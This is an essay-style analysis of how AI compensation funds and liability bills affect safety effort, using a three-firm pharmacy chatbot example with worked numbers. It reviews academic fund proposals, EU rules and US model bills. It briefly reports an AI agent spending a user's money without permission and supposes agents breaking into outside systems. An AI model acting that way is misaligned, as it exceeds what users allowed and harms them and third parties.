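Rating works best when harm is frequent. Suppose a careless pharmacy chatbot injures 20 people a year and a careful one injures 10. Over three years the totals would be about 60 and 30, a difference that chance would rarely produce, so a fund could charge the two pharmacies different levies with some confidence. But suppose the harm is a single disaster with a yearly chance of 1% for a careless developer and 0.5% for a careful one. After three years, 97% of careless developers and 98.5% of careful ones would have a clean record, so the fund would charge them the same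 levy.

A levy based on a three-year record also responds slowly when products change every few months. Under New Zealand's rules, an injury in the year to March 2026 first affects the levy from April 2027. By then, a developer might have replaced the model that caused the harm several times. The higher levy would still punish the firm for earlier carelessness, so a firm that expected this would have a reason to take care. But a low levy would be little evidence that the firm's current model was safe, and a start-up that planned to sell or close within two years could ignore the levy.

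The fund would also have to decide which firms' records each injury goes on. An injured worker usually has one employer, but three firms contributed to the patient's chatbot. If the fund recovered a third of each payout from each firm through later levies, the firms would have the same incentives as under equal strict shares. Basing levies on past claims therefore restores some of the incentive that a flat levy removes, but it does not solve the free-riding problem.

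If the fund gives a discount for work it can verify, like the one for trained motorcyclists, it doesn't have to wait for accidents or decide whose record they belong on. Like a single insurer covering all three firms, the fund could offer the fine-tuner a discount larger than the cost of its test and still save money. The fund would have to know which tests are worth paying for and check that firms ran them properly.

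## What current AI bills and fund proposals would do to safety effort

A fund that rewards verified safety work could avoid much of the free-riding problem, but few proposed AI funds would reward such work. Their designers mainly want to pay victims quickly and keep useful technology on the market. Legislators have mostly preferred rules that make AI firms, especially developers, liable in court. Those rules would raise safety effort where victims now recover little, though some would give the fine-tuner and the deployer no new reason to take care.

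### Funds that pay without proof of fault

Pearl's *Compensation at the Crossroads* proposes a fund for people injured by fully automated vehicles, based on the US vaccine fund. The federal road safety agency would run it, and a tax on vehicle sales would pay for it. Victims could claim on a simple form if they gave up their right to sue. Manufacturers would get protection from lawsuits if they joined a programme to share data and improve their designs. Participation would be voluntary for both victims and manufacturers.

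Unless the tax varied with a vehicle's safety, building a safer vehicle would not lower a manufacturer's tax. Pearl expects the data programme to make up for some of this missing incentive, partly by giving the regulator information it needs.

The victim's choice between a fund payment and a lawsuit also preserves some liability. Suppose a chatbot fund followed the same plan and paid the pharmacy's patient $60,000 of her $90,000 loss. Ignoring legal costs, she would sue only if her chance of winning were above two thirds, so a firm that left clear evidence of carelessness would still face lawsuits. If the fund paid the full $90,000, she would have no reason to sue. A more generous fund therefore removes more of the firm's existing incentive to be careful.

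Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* also takes the vaccine fund as a model, but starts from the theory that lawsuits exist to let victims hold someone accountable for breaching a duty owed to them. Under this theory, a patient who can't show a breach has no claim, however badly she was injured. Sie therefore rejects strict liability for the whole supply chain and would compensate such patients through a no-fault programme.

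For those patients, the fund would not replace any liability. If patients who could prove a breach could still sue, firms would have the same incentives as now. But Sie also thinks "economic disincentives" should not deter the people who develop and use medical AI, which is hard to reconcile with a levy based on a firm's record. Such a levy could discourage some useful products, though it would fall most heavily on careless firms.

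Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund for regulatory sandboxes, which let selected firms test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. These firms usually remain liable for harm to others. Tran argues that the state should help pay because it helps create the risk by designing and supervising the tests. A no-fault fund would also spare victims the difficulties of proof, protect small firms from large claims and increase public trust.

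Tran suggests that the fund could operate alongside strict liability, but leaves open whether it should replace lawsuits and how the state and the firms should split the cost. If the state paid the full cost and barred lawsuits, the firms would have no financial reason to take care. If the state instead recovered each payout from the firms in equal parts, they would have the same incentives as under equal strict shares. A sandbox supervisor could make up for weak incentives by requiring particular tests, but only if it knew which tests mattered.

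*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares three policies for harm caused by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The "stick" is ordinary liability, the "carrot" is immunity in return for audits and disclosure, and the "net" is no-fault compensation. Haykel wants policymakers to work out how to combine them.

A fund could strengthen incentives where losses are too small to sue over. In one of the report's cases, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, so a fund that refunded such losses would replace almost no liability. If it also charged the developer for each refund, the developer would have a new financial reason to prevent these errors.

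*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines harm that crosses borders. In one example, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open-weight American model. If the chatbot gives false information, the company's liability is fairly clear, but the model developer's is unsettled. A developer that the courts can't reach has as little reason to take care as a firm with no assets.

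Tran considers pooled funds, strict liability and "channelling", which places all the liability on one party, as possible principles for an international scheme. He proposes no specific design, because countries competing over AI are unlikely to agree on one. Tran also asks why public money should cover the risks of a private technology that, unlike vaccination, doesn't clearly produce a public good. The same question applies to a state-backed sandbox fund, although the state has at least approved the tests in that case.

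### Rules that make firms liable in court

The European Union's revised product liability directive applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness. Firms liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a firm that pays can seek contribution from the others under national law. However, a manufacturer can agree by contract not to reclaim money from a very small company that supplied a defective software component. If the fine-tuner had such an agreement, it would pay only if the patient sued it directly.

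The EU also planned a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such a law after incidents involving AI agents, including questions about who is responsible for harm during testing. The product liability directive may not cover such harm if the system has not yet reached the market.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published two model bills for US states, which have no legal force unless a legislature passes them. The institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. Frontier developers are those that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a model capable of catastrophic harm.

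Under this bill, a catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Deaths and injuries from one developer's models can be added together over 12 months, so 500 strokes caused by those models in a year could qualify, though a single stroke would not.

The threshold makes a developer's incentive to prevent harm depend on how much harm it expects. If each stroke cost $90,000 and strokes were the only harm, the developer would owe nothing under the bill for 499 strokes and $45 million for 500. A developer that expected about 100 strokes would have little reason under the bill to reduce the number to 50, while one that expected about 500 would have a very strong reason to prevent a few.

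Under the bill, victims of a catastrophe could collect full damages from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. That developer could then seek partial reimbursement from the other developers according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The pharmacy chain and the medical software company would be exempt, though victims could still sue them under other laws. If the bill covered all the harm in the three-firm example, it would work like strict liability on one firm. Patients would be as safe as under equal strict shares, but at a higher total cost, and the other two firms would have no new incentive to prevent harm. The bill works best, then, if the developer can prevent harm more cheaply than the other two firms.

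The bill would also void any contract that makes another firm cover a frontier developer's liability under the bill. The Future of Life Institute argues that developers use contracts to pass liability to firms with little ability to test the models. But when a fine-tuner's hidden work creates the danger, a promise to cover the resulting loss would give the fine-tuner a reason to be careful. The developer could still demand test results before granting access. An open-weight developer, which has no such control over access, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release, including those caused by models others derived from its own.

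The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would cover the whole supply chain and apply even to harms short of catastrophe. If a court found the model defective, every developer, distributor or deployer whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. A company that fine-tunes a model for resale would count as a distributor. The base model's developer could escape liability if it proved that someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm, but routine fine-tuning would not count as such an alteration.

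To decide whether a model was defective, courts would consider how well the firms had tested it, controlled access to it and monitored its behaviour, and whether people could have intervened in time. Good safety work could therefore help a firm by preventing harm and by making a finding of defect less likely. In the three-firm example, the expected loss would be close to 52 if courts judged this work as accurately as an ideal negligence rule requires, and 84 if they treated every harmful answer as a defect and divided the damages equally.

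When dividing the loss, courts would also consider each firm's access to information about the risks. This would tend to increase the developer's share, since the developer usually knows most about the model. It could also make a pharmacy reluctant to ask for test results. But a pharmacy that didn't ask could still be liable, because the bill covers failures to warn of dangers that a firm should have known.

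Developers would have to keep safety records for at least six years, and a court could assume that any missing records would have counted against them. The main weakness of a fault test is that carelessness can stay hidden, so this requirement might increase safety effort as much as the rules on who pays.

In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would combine liability with direct regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described it on 4 December as a discussion draft with one Republican backer. The Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A company hacked by an AI agent would probably count as a third party, but a patient who chose to use a chatbot might not.

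The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block dangerous models. It would impose civil penalties and require incident reports, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and states could adopt stronger protections. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

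Other American proposals either rely on fault or make it easier to sue. Senate negotiators reportedly wanted to impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, introduced in 2025, would make developers liable for failing to use reasonable care (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

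Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to make both the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to prevent harm.

### The designs side by side

In the table, "open" means the proposal or its published summary does not settle the point. The table omits Haykel's net and the paper on cross-border harm because neither is a specific design.

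| Design | Status in December 2026 | Who pays | Does a firm's bill fall with its own effort? | Contribution or recourse | Are lawsuits barred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's vehicle fund | Academic proposal | Makers, through a sales tax | Not through a flat tax | Open | Only for victims who choose the fund |
| Sie's medical AI fund | Academic proposal | Open | Not if it copies the vaccine fund's flat tax | Open | Open |
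| Tran's sandbox fund | Academic proposal | The state, perhaps with firms | Only if firms stay liable or pay a rated share | Open | Open |
| EU product liability directive | Applies from 9 December | Firms liable for a defective product | Yes, in proportion to the firm's share | Contribution under national law | No |
| Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill | Model bill | Frontier developers | Yes, if the harm may pass the threshold | Contribution by causal share | No |
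| Future of Life Institute's product liability bill | Model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Yes, through less harm and the defect test | Contribution by causal share | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developers | Yes, for harm to third parties | Open | No |

The fund proposals cover more victims because none requires proof of a defect or carelessness, but the liability rules tie a firm's costs more closely to its safety work. A fund could do both if its levy depended on what each firm does.

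### How closely a levy must follow a firm's work

Suppose a fund replaces lawsuits in the three-firm example, and each firm's levy falls by a fraction r of the loss its own effort prevents. One unit of effort then reduces the firm's levy by 4r, so each firm chooses an effort of 4r. The expected loss is 100 − 48r, and the three firms together spend 24r² on effort.

| r | Effort by each firm | Expected loss | Total cost | Extra levies per $1 of extra payouts |
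|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flat levy) | 0 | 100 | 100 | $0 |
| 1/5 | 0.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 | $0.60 |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 84 | 86.7 | $1 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 76 | 82 | $1.50 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 64 | 77.5 | $2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 52 | 76 | $3 |

The fund produces more safety effort than equal strict shares only if r is greater than one third. At r = 1/2, the expected loss is 76 and the total cost is 82, compared with 84 and 86.7 under equal strict shares.

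The last column assumes that the fund bases levies only on how much harm occurred. It can then charge each of the three firms at most one third of the harm without collecting more than it pays out. At r = 1/2, a $90,000 stroke would raise each firm's levy by $45,000, or $135,000 in total. The fund could return the extra $45,000 through fixed yearly rebates, but if it kept the money, it would profit from strokes, which is the problem Eswaran and Kotwal raised.

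Evidence about which firm caused a stroke can raise r without creating a surplus. Suppose each stroke results from one firm's failure, and the fund can identify that firm in a quarter of cases. It charges that firm the full payout and splits the other payouts equally among the three firms. If the fine-tuner prevents a stroke that its own work would have caused, it saves the full payout in a quarter of cases and a third of it in the rest, so r = 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. The levies still add up to the payouts.

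The causal shares in the Future of Life Institute's two bills could have a similar effect among the firms they cover. But the shares help less when failures by the developer and the fine-tuner combine to cause a stroke, because no single firm is responsible.

If patients can still sue, the fund can beat equal strict shares with a smaller r. For example, if lawsuits already make each firm bear a sixth of the harm it could prevent, the fund does better once r is greater than a sixth. If the levy is delayed, the fund needs a larger r. A start-up that expects a levy at r = 1/2, but has only a 60% chance of still being in business when the levy is due, will act as if r were 0.3.

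### Recourse, deductibles and audits

Recourse can give a careless firm a stronger incentive than an equal share does, even if it often fails. Suppose the test that the fine-tuner skips would cost $3,000 a year. If the fund always reclaimed the full payout from a careless firm, skipping the test would cost the fine-tuner an expected $9,000 a year. If the fund succeeded only a third of the time, the expected cost would be $3,000, just enough to justify the test. Under an equal strict share, running the test would save the fine-tuner only $1,500 a year.

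A fund would have more money and time than a patient to prove carelessness. It would also see many similar cases and might have the power to demand records. However, a state fund with a secure tax income may not pursue firms unless the law requires it. Recourse also gives firms no reason to take precautions beyond those a court would expect, and it recovers little from a fine-tuner with no assets.

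A deductible makes firms pay the first part of each claim themselves. If the three firms split the first $30,000 of the patient's loss equally, each would pay $10,000, r would be 1/9, and the expected loss would be 94.7. Raising the deductible to the whole $90,000 would restore equal strict shares. An affordable deductible would have almost no effect for a catastrophe, since r would be only 0.001 if each firm paid $1 million of a $1 billion loss. A deductible suits frequent, moderate harms better, though it gives firms a reason to hide small claims.

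Audits would let a fund offer the same kind of discount as a single insurer could. If the discount just covered the fine-tuner's $3,000 test, the fund would still save money as long as the audit cost less than $1,500. But the discount would reward only the work that auditors check. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which could provide some of the expertise a fund would need.

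Policymakers can also make audits or disclosure a condition of protection from lawsuits. Both Haykel's incentive and the RISE Act, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis, take this approach. The bill would shield AI developers who disclose information about how they train their models and what they design them to do, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). Disclosure alone doesn't guarantee safety, since a developer could honestly report that it had done very little testing.

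Immunity from lawsuits is also worth little where lawsuits rarely succeed. Suppose the fine-tuner could gain immunity by passing an audit that required its $3,000 test. If patients could prove carelessness in only one case in ten, the fine-tuner would expect to pay $900 a year without immunity, so it would skip both the test and the audit. Stronger liability would make immunity more attractive, so the two policies may work better together than separately.

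### Rating a levy when disasters are rare

A fund can't use serious accidents to tell careful developers from careless ones if most developers have had none, but it could use minor incidents. Suppose a careless developer's agents break into outside systems 20 times a year and a careful developer's do so 10 times. If one break-in in 2,000 leads to a $10 billion disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% for the careless developer and 0.5% for the careful one. Each break-in adds an expected loss of $5 million. If the fund charged that amount per break-in, the careless developer would pay $100 million a year and the careful one $50 million, even if no disaster had happened.

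An incident-based levy works only if the same safety measures prevent both minor break-ins and disasters. Otherwise, a developer could reduce its levy by eliminating harmless incidents while the dangerous ones remained. The levy would also give developers a reason to hide incidents. If the fund discovered one in five hidden break-ins, it would have to charge more than $25 million for each one it found to make reporting worthwhile. The SAFE AI Act's compulsory incident reports could help, as could a rule requiring the fund to assume the worst when records are missing.

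Alternatively, the fund could estimate each developer's risk from inspections and tests. Such estimates can be very inaccurate. Nuclear insurers and the US government gave probabilities for the same kind of accident that differed by a factor of fifty. But a consistent error would not remove the incentive. If the fund always estimated half the true risk, a developer that reduced its expected loss by $50 million would save $25 million, so r would be 1/2. Missing a precaution altogether would be worse, because the developer would then get nothing for taking it.

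A levy based on estimated risk also collects money before the disaster, so it can give a safety incentive to firms that could never pay the damages afterwards. The Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill relies on damages and does not require developers to carry insurance.

### The case for fast and certain payment

Supporters of funds can reply that lawsuits now give firms little incentive to be careful, so barring them would do little harm to safety effort. If patients win only one case in ten, the threat of lawsuits would not persuade the fine-tuner to run even a $1,000 test, so a flat-levy fund that barred lawsuits would not change its decision. The patient would be much better off with a guaranteed $60,000 than with a one-in-ten chance of $90,000. The argument weakens if better records later make carelessness easier to prove, because patients who can't sue couldn't use that evidence.

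Pearl adds that uncertainty about liability could delay a technology that saves lives. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 crashes over a given distance, and automated vehicles would cause 20. If each did half of the driving, there would be 60 crashes. A fund might make manufacturers less careful, so that automated vehicles would cause 25 crashes over the same distance instead of 20, but it might also raise their share of the driving to 60%. The total would then fall to 55.

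The same reasoning supports a fund for the pharmacy's chatbot only if the chatbot gives better advice than patients would otherwise get. If most patients would have asked a pharmacist, encouraging more people to use the chatbot could increase harm even if the firms' safety effort stayed the same.

No-fault payment can be slow, as the long waits at the US vaccine fund show. But a fund can keep recourse and a rated levy without delaying payment. It could pay the patient as soon as it accepted that the chatbot's advice had led to her stroke, then take as long as it needed to find out which firm's work had failed.
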